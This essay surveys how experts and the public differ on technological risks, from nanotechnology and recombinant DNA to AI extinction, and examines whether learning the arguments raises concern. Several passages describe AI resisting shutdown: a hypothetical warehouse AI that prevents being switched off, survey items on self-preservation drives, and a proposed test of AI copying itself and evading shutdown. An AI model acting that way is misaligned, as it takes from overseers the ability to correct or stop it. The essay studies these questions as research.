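Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules, is an exception to the usual pattern. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults with a postal survey of 363 highly cited nanotechnology researchers. Both surveys used the same questions about seven possible risks.

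The researchers were more worried than the public about two risks of nanotechnology, pollution and new health problems. Over 30% of researchers saw a possible health risk, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance with samples of this size. According to Dietram Scheufele, whom the blog quotes, scientists were saying "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," rather than reporting a problem.

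Scientists had been discussing the lack of safety research for some time, and campaigners had pressed the US government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Little of this reached the public, because news coverage was mostly positive. The public may have been calm simply because people hadn't heard about the problem.

The public was more worried about the other five risks: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The last is nanotechnology's closest equivalent to an extinction scenario, since some writers feared that tiny machines could copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. About one in ten members of the public considered these robots a risk, compared with one in twenty researchers, according to a summary from the NSF, the American science agency that funded the work. The researchers therefore worried more than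 the public about untested materials, which they handled every day, and less about self-replicating robots, which were familiar from novels.

A smaller Swiss study, of 375 lay people and 46 experts, found that experts saw less risk in nanotechnology than lay people did, which is the more usual pattern. But it used a convenience sample of experts (whoever was easy to reach), so Scheufele's comparison is stronger evidence.

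Scientists were worried about recombinant DNA before most of the public had heard of it. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the modified bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other leading researchers published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of experiment.

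The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some of the work at Harvard and MIT.

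By then, many of the scientists were becoming less worried. Studies suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began loosening its rules in the late 1970s and exempted most experiments within a few years. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter, became one of the harshest critics of the restrictions.

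The biologists had selfish reasons to worry less, since they wanted to continue their research and feared that Congress would regulate it. But they also had real evidence for worrying less, and the cancer-spreading bacteria they had imagined never appeared.

### Divisions among experts

Experts' views can differ by field. In Pew's 2015 survey, 53% of engineers favoured more fracking, compared with 42% of earth scientists and 25% of scientists in biology and medicine. When judging the same technology, a biologist may think first of contaminated water, while an engineer may think first of a well that works.

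Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found similar divisions over nuclear waste in a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, published in 1993. Life scientists saw more risk from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, respondents at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, in federal organisations or in private laboratories. The survey can't show whether working somewhere changes people's views or whether people choose employers who share them.

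Toxicologists' employers also affected which evidence they trusted. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, who gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The public tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose, while the toxicologists took the dose into account. But toxicologists in industry thought chemicals were more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did.

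Industry toxicologists were also slightly more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests predict effects on people. But when a test suggested that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to trust it less than the others did. The public's trust in animal tests rose sharply when the tests found evidence of cancer. Industry toxicologists and the public both seem to have judged the method partly by whether they liked the result.

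Toxicologists were sharply divided over animal tests, which are central to their science. Neil and colleagues argued that this uncertainty left room for employers' interests to influence scientific judgement. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995), a Canadian follow-up, found that toxicologists' technical judgements were also associated with their gender and worldview.

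Such findings raise doubts about how much of the expert–public gap comes from expertise. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little good evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones compared groups that also differed in other ways that affect risk perception. If most of the experts are men and half of the public are women, for example, a gender gap could look like an effect of expertise. The white male effect makes this a serious possibility in American studies.

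Slovic's ranking is open to the same criticism. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, point out that it relied on only 15 experts from mixed backgrounds, including a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. These experts' low ranking of nuclear power's risk is therefore weak evidence of what nuclear engineers think. The lay groups were convenience samples from one town.

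The gap on GM food is too big for sex and education alone to explain. Pew found that men were 10 points more likely than the whole public to call GM food safe, and graduates 12 points more likely. If the two effects add up, about 59% of male graduates would have called it safe, still 29 points below the scientists. The 20-point gap on nuclear power is weaker evidence of a disagreement about risk, because men were more supportive than women and the question was about building plants, which people may oppose because of cost.

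### The gap on AI

AI experts are much less uneasy about AI in general than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 randomly selected American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences covering research, ethics, policy and business.

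| Answer | AI experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
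| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

These questions measure general AI concern. The 36-point gap on the first question is larger than the gap on nuclear power and smaller than the one on GM food. But the gap between experts and the public disappears for inaccurate information and bias, which are faults of systems the experts know well. The nanotechnology researchers also worried at least as much as the public about shortcomings in their own work, and less about effects on jobs.

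Some of the experts' optimism may come from their position rather than their knowledge. Three-quarters of them expected to benefit from AI personally, which is reasonable for people who build careers on it. The public might think better of AI too if they stood to gain as much.

Gender doesn't explain much of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. This difference of 27 points is much larger than the one among the public, where the figures were 22% and 12%. The overall result of 56% implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. If half of them had been, the share of optimists would have been

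0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

which is still more than 32 points above the public's 17%. Women who specialise in AI were also more optimistic than men in the general population. Rowe and Wright's objection therefore removes about 6 points from a gap of 39, though experts and the public also differ in education, income and age.

Experts' views on AI vary by employer, as they did on nuclear waste and toxic chemicals. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. Industry staff may be loyal to their employers, or they may know about precautions that outsiders can't see. But the AI Impacts survey found no matching difference by employer in researchers' median estimates of extinction risk.

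In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked directly about extinction. They surveyed 1,100 members of a German online panel and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, about 71 things AI might do or cause. Participants rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

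| Average rating over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Compared with the public, the experts expected AI to do more, with less risk and more benefit, but even they rated the scenarios slightly negatively overall. When Brauner and colleagues predicted people's overall verdicts from their ratings of risk and benefit, benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Lay people who saw high risk also tended to see little benefit (a correlation of −0.64), but this link was much weaker among the experts (−0.30). Many lay people may start with a general like or dislike of AI and rate its risks and benefits to match.

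The public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and AI escaping human control as more likely than the experts did. This looks like the usual gap, but the evidence is weak because only about 25 experts rated each scenario (each participant rated 15 of the 71). If ratings of a single scenario vary as much as the ratings do overall, the experts' average for it has a margin of error of about 26 points.

The small number of experts also weakens another of the study's conclusions. Brauner and colleagues found that experts' likelihood ratings differed more from one scenario to the next than the public's, and took this as a sign of a more nuanced view. But an average of 25 answers is noisier than an average of about 230, so chance probably explains some of that variation.

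Rowe and Wright's criticism also applies to this study. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The researchers recruited the experts from their networks, from public lists of authors and speakers, and through colleagues who passed on the invitation. The experts answered in English and the public in German.

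Other comparisons give conflicting results on catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public thought a serious AI disaster much less likely than experts did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the opposite pattern among people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, their average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers who had answered a similar question for AI Impacts. But people who attend such an event are not typical of the public, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the researchers' question.

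Experts are clearly more positive than the public about AI in general, but it isn't clear which group thinks extinction is more likely. The surveys may conflict partly because they used different answer formats. The German public looked more alarmed than experts on a rating scale, while the American public looked less alarmed than experts when asked for a probability.

### Which earlier case does AI resemble?

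A comparison with GM food suggests that the public will turn out to be too worried about AI, while a comparison with nanotechnology suggests that researchers may know about problems the public hasn't noticed. The table lists four features that affect how much weight the experts' opinion deserved in each case.

| Case | Track record at the time | Agreement among experts | Accidents to learn from | Who raised the alarm |
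| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power, 2014 | Decades of operation | Moderate: 65% favoured more plants | Several, including Chernobyl | Campaigners and some scientists |
| GM food, 2014 | About 20 years on sale | Strong: 88% called it safe | No confirmed harm to health from eating it | Mainly campaigners |
| Nanotechnology, 2007 | Little safety research | Divided on health | Few | Scientists and campaigners |
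| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Almost none | Divided | None, but tests were possible | Leading researchers |
| Extinction by AI | None | Very divided | Only small ones | Outside thinkers, then leading researchers and company heads |

Scientists who called GM food safe could point to years of tests and to millions of people who had eaten it. AI's track record comes from systems much weaker than those that might cause extinction, so a chatbot's good behaviour is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. In this respect, AI is most like recombinant DNA in 1974, when biologists could learn little about a possible epidemic from a small laboratory culture.

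AI experts agree far less about risk than experts on GM food did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. These are extremes, but the AI Impacts survey showed that ordinary researchers also disagree widely.

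The toxicologists resemble AI researchers most closely in how much they agree with each other. They disagreed about whether results in rats apply to people, and AI researchers disagree about whether we can predict the behaviour of much more capable models from that of today's. In both fields, experts can accept the same experimental results and still draw opposite conclusions about the danger. So if most AI researchers said the danger was small, that would be weaker evidence than the 88% of scientists who called GM food safe.

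AI most resembles nuclear power in how people react to accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic argued that a small accident has large effects when people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands the technology. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face seems to have had a similar effect. It killed nobody, but it horrified many people in the Engagious focus groups and prompted Altman to talk of slowing down.

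Nuclear power and AI differ in their worst possible accidents. Chernobyl was about as bad as a reactor accident can get, and engineers could study it and change their designs, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI accident that caused human extinction. Smaller AI accidents can show that models behave dangerously or that safeguards fail, but a long period without a serious accident wouldn't show that a much more capable system is safe.

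Recombinant DNA is also the closest match to AI in who raised the alarm. In both fields, some of the most accomplished researchers warned about their own work, whereas most of the opposition to GM food came from outside the field. But years before most leading AI researchers signed any public warning, outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom were arguing that superintelligence could be dangerous.

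The biologists' motives were also easier to judge. They stopped the experiments that worried them, and they gave their warning before there was an industry to promote. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later. Most of the AI leaders who signed the extinction statement in 2023 already had products to sell and kept developing more powerful systems.

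Berg and his colleagues were sincere and knew more about the technique than anyone else, yet the danger they feared proved small. Alarm among leading researchers can therefore be mistaken. But the biologists changed their minds after a few years of experiments on the organisms that worried them, and AI researchers can't yet run equivalent experiments on superintelligence.

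## Does knowledge of the arguments raise concern?

People who know more about AI, or have thought more about where it is heading, are often more worried about extinction. This is true among AI researchers, students and the American public. One explanation is that people who study the case for danger find it convincing. But we would see the same pattern if people who were already worried were more likely to study it.

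### The link in different groups

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. But on the question about long-run outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Those who had thought more gave a higher median to extremely good outcomes, 15% compared with 10%, so they weren't more pessimistic in general.

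The survey report also contains a much larger difference, which is hard to believe. According to the report, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But only 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%. All three figures can be right only if almost none of the roughly 970 remaining respondents gave at least 10%.

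Students who have taken a class on AI also seem more concerned. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, asked 273 students whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% agreed. Agreement was more common among the 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI than among the other 175, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 200 surveys (p = 0.005). Such a class probably spends more time on how AI works than on whether it could cause human extinction. Students who already expect AI to transform the world also have more reason to take one.

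In April 2023, 63% of Americans who frequently used AI were concerned that it could cause human extinction, compared with 37% of those who had never used it. Age may explain part of this gap, since YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30% of those aged 65 and over. Age is unlikely to explain all of it, because frequent users were at least as concerned as adults under 30, even though many frequent users must have been 30 or older. Frequent users and never-users were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not just more willing to say they were concerned about anything.

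In late 2024, YouGov asked people how much they knew about AI. Of those who said "a great deal", 49% were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. Only about 130 people gave that answer. The gap between them and everyone else was about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12 after allowing for weighting, so it is probably real. But people who say they know a great deal don't always know more than others.

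### Findings that don't fit

Americans' concern about extinction fell as AI use spread, the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people fear extinction. The share who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% at the end of the year. Over the same period, the share concerned about extinction fell from 39% (YouGov, 2024) to 36%, continuing a decline since April 2023. Worry may have been associated with an interest in AI's future that was unusually strong among early adopters and that later users didn't share.

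The Harvard students were also less worried than the general public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge raised concern. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about extinction, compared with 40% of the students nine months later. The students had almost certainly had more exposure to AI, since nearly 90% of them used it. In Travis M.'s regression for Clearer Thinking, knowledge of AI did not predict general concern about it.

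A third contrary result comes from people who attended a talk on AI risk at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the talk, people who had read or heard a great deal about the subject gave estimates of the risk no higher than people who had heard little. Self-selection weakens this evidence, because somebody who knows little about AI risk but chooses to attend a talk on it is probably already worried. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports, for example, that 67% of the audience at a Canadian public debate in June 2023 accepted that AI was an existential threat before the speakers had begun.

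### Tools and agents

Most of these surveys measured interest in AI or experience with it, rather than knowledge of the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field came closer by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew four concepts from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their ultimate goals are. For example, an AI whose only goal is to run a warehouse efficiently has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't run the warehouse while off.

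Only 21% of the experts knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. More of them, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

Field also asked the experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table paraphrases the statements and gives each group's average.

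| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
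| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

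The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. At least 20% must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks are overstated.

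Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so this knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

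A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. On average, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose they also scored two points higher on a five-point scale of familiarity with instrumental convergence. If they were 8% of those who answered, and the standard deviations were about 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for the statement, the difference between the two groups would by itself give a correlation of

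−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) = −0.16

even if familiarity made no difference among the other researchers. The correlation may therefore show little more than that safety researchers know the vocabulary of their own field and are worried.

Knowing the vocabulary is also different from knowing the argument. Half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term well. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than others to expect such drives, but they disagreed much more with their colleagues about whether we could switch off a dangerous system. All four safety concepts came from writing by people who take the danger seriously, so someone who had carefully studied the objections could still have scored badly.

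The most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself. This counts against the idea that understanding the technology makes people worry, though it doesn't show that these experts worry because they misunderstand it. A safety researcher may have spent years on questions about future systems without needing some of the statistical methods on Field's list.

Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, so interest in AI safety could have affected who took part. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey, so they are a poor sample of safety researchers in general. All of them had also chosen to work in AI safety.

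### How self-selection could produce the link

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 are worried about extinction, and none has read anything about AI safety yet. Over the next few years, 30% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others move into safety research, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move into safety research | 60 | 40 | 60% |
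| Stay in other AI research | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| All researchers | 200 | 800 | 20% |

In this example, safety researchers are now almost four times as likely to be worried as their colleagues. If everyone in safety research learns about instrumental convergence and nobody else does, 60% of those who know the concept will be worried, compared with 16% of those who don't. Learning about it has changed nobody's opinion, but the gap could easily be mistaken for evidence that the concept alarms people.

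Worry can also lead people to learn about AI without changing jobs. A worried student might take a class on AI, or a worried programmer might read about it at weekends, and both might then tell a pollster that they know a lot about it. As with recruits to AI companies, knowledge and worry could remain correlated even if learning made people *less* worried.

Both processes could be at work, since a slightly worried person might read an essay, become more worried and then read ten more. To find out how much of the link comes from learning, we need to measure how people's worry changes after they hear the arguments, preferably in people who didn't choose to hear them.

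### Giving people the arguments

Field tested this in the same survey by randomly giving each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals, a well-known essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts rated the nine statements before and after reading.

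Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear effect, and the experts reacted much the same to all four readings. Random assignment makes this a better test than comparing people who had already chosen what to read. But only 87 experts reached this stage, about 22 for each reading. They spent less than five minutes on a text, and many had probably heard similar warnings before. The experiment makes a large immediate effect on experts unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

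AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested a wider range of arguments on the public. About 570 people in four polls estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven texts, including a control, and estimated again.

When the texts included counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise them, and the average increase was 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. One of the organisers called the project "a casual little survey" on the AI Impacts blog. How much people's estimates changed also depended on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. Still, the result suggests that the effect of learning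 about AI risk depends on which side's arguments people read.

The largest shift came at the Harvard event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

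Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by just one. Most people (61%) stayed in the same range. Those who had previously heard least about the subject moved most:

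| Had heard or read about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if the arguments were persuasive but could persuade each person only once. The average change among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing.

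The event had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending an hour with a confident speaker and a sympathetic audience. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt that a higher number was the expected answer, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the report on the event. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the change may not have lasted.

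Despite these weaknesses, the event is reasonable evidence that a persuasive talk can raise concern among interested newcomers, at least for an evening. But it doesn't show that such talks explain why safety researchers are so worried. The newcomers already put the risk at around 50% when they arrived, roughly ten times the median among AI researchers, and long study of the arguments wasn't what had worried them.

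### Two months of debate

Sceptics might change their minds if they engaged with the arguments for weeks rather than minutes. The 2022 forecasting tournament tested this poorly, because its participants had many other dangers to discuss and little time for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

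The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned participants were safety researchers and others who knew AI well, and the organisers chose them partly for their ability to explain the case for concern. Over eight weeks, participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

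Each participant estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points, while their mean fell. Percentage points are misleading for comparing this with the six-point rise at Harvard, because the two groups started from such different estimates. In terms of odds, the sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 and the Harvard mean by about 1.3. Better evidence that the debate didn't persuade the sceptics is that five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

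Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. Only one of the six clearly cited a better understanding of a point in the debate, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

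Ignorance of the arguments can't easily explain why the sceptics remained sceptical. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But if 80 hours of reading and debate didn't persuade the sceptics, few AI researchers who worry about extinction can have been persuaded just by learning the arguments, unless they were more open to persuasion to begin with.

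That last condition matters because the institute chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had held to that view through months of discussion. They were among the people least likely to change their minds, and the concerned participants had equally firm views. Disagreements between experts in other fields are also hard to settle this way. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with their intellectual opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

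The two sides at the institute agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned). They also gave similar odds that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years (30% among sceptics, 40% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

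Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Someone can understand both starting points well and still find one much more convincing.

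Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which discoveries before 2030 would do most to change their minds. One of the strongest candidates was whether an independent test would show that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if it did, and concerned participants would become less worried if it didn't. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the organisers calculated that learning the result would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. That average weights each possible result by how likely participants thought it was, so an alarming result could move a sceptic much further. Sceptics generally said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems, which they could not get from further reading.

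## What can be inferred from who believes a claim

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk. Most people will never spend nearly that long on it, so they have to decide how much weight to give other people's opinions. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree.

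How strongly a person's belief supports a claim depends largely on how they came to hold it. In one of Goldman's examples, your eyes are closed and you hear someone describing the make and colour of passing cars. You have reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. His descriptions could still be correct, but they no longer give you any reason to think so.

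### How far a warning should change our minds

A person's belief is evidence for a claim if that person would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose 60% of insiders at AI companies would warn the public if the danger were real, and 40% would do so even if it were not. A warning from an insider picked at random is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. For someone who thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real, such a warning changes the odds from 1 to 19 to 1.5 to 19, which is a probability of 1.5/20.5, or about 7%.

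An insider's silence is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, which lowers a 5% probability to 3.4%. If ten insiders decide independently and six of them warn, the four silences cancel four of the warnings. The other two warnings multiply the odds by 1.5² = 2.25, which raises the probability from 5% to 10.6%. If only four of the ten warn, the probability falls to 2.3%, even though a newspaper could accurately report that four insiders had warned.

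We usually hear about warnings through the news, which covers people who speak up and not those who don't. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and at least one of them would probably resign with a public warning whether or not the danger was real. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic should therefore change our estimate of the danger less than the same act by an employee we had picked in advance. The reasons he gave may deserve more weight than the fact that he resigned.

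The ratio also depends on what the speaker stands to gain. In this table, the chances of a warning are hypothetical, and each row starts from a 5% probability that the danger is real.

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after no warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical insider | 60% | 40% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Someone with a career in AI safety | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
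| Someone who sells AI for a living | 20% | 5% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Someone who repeats whatever friends believe | 50% | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Biased people tell us most when they speak against their bias. If safety researchers are biased toward warning of disaster, we learn little from one who does so, but quite a lot from one who decides that there is nothing to warn about. With people who sell AI, we learn more from a warning than from reassurance, as long as warnings are bad for sales, which critics of the AI companies dispute.

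### Goldman's tests

Goldman lists five things a novice can check: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allows for a weaker kind of expert, who knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may be wrong about the main question. Plenty of people on both sides are experts on AI extinction in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the stronger sense.

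Novices often can't check experts' premises, so Goldman suggests comparing how well each side answers the other's arguments. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other has none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. This test hasn't settled the dispute about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, each side could state the other's best arguments and still rejected them. But some of the premises aren't technical, so novices can assess more of this dispute than they could of one about organic chemistry. Anyone can think about whether people would switch off a dangerous system that their hospitals and banks relied on.

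Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, replied to the extinction statement with an argument that non-experts can assess. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories instead believed that the danger required a further scientific breakthrough, harms that AI already causes should come first. Even a novice can see that the companies didn't shut down. But a signatory could reply that preparing for the breakthrough might take decades. The argument is also about what to do first, so it provides little evidence about how probable extinction is.

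Credentials don't settle the matter either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is effectively zero. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because established experts award it to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. The experts who gave this award were honouring work on neural networks, and no comparable body certifies people as good judges of humanity's future.

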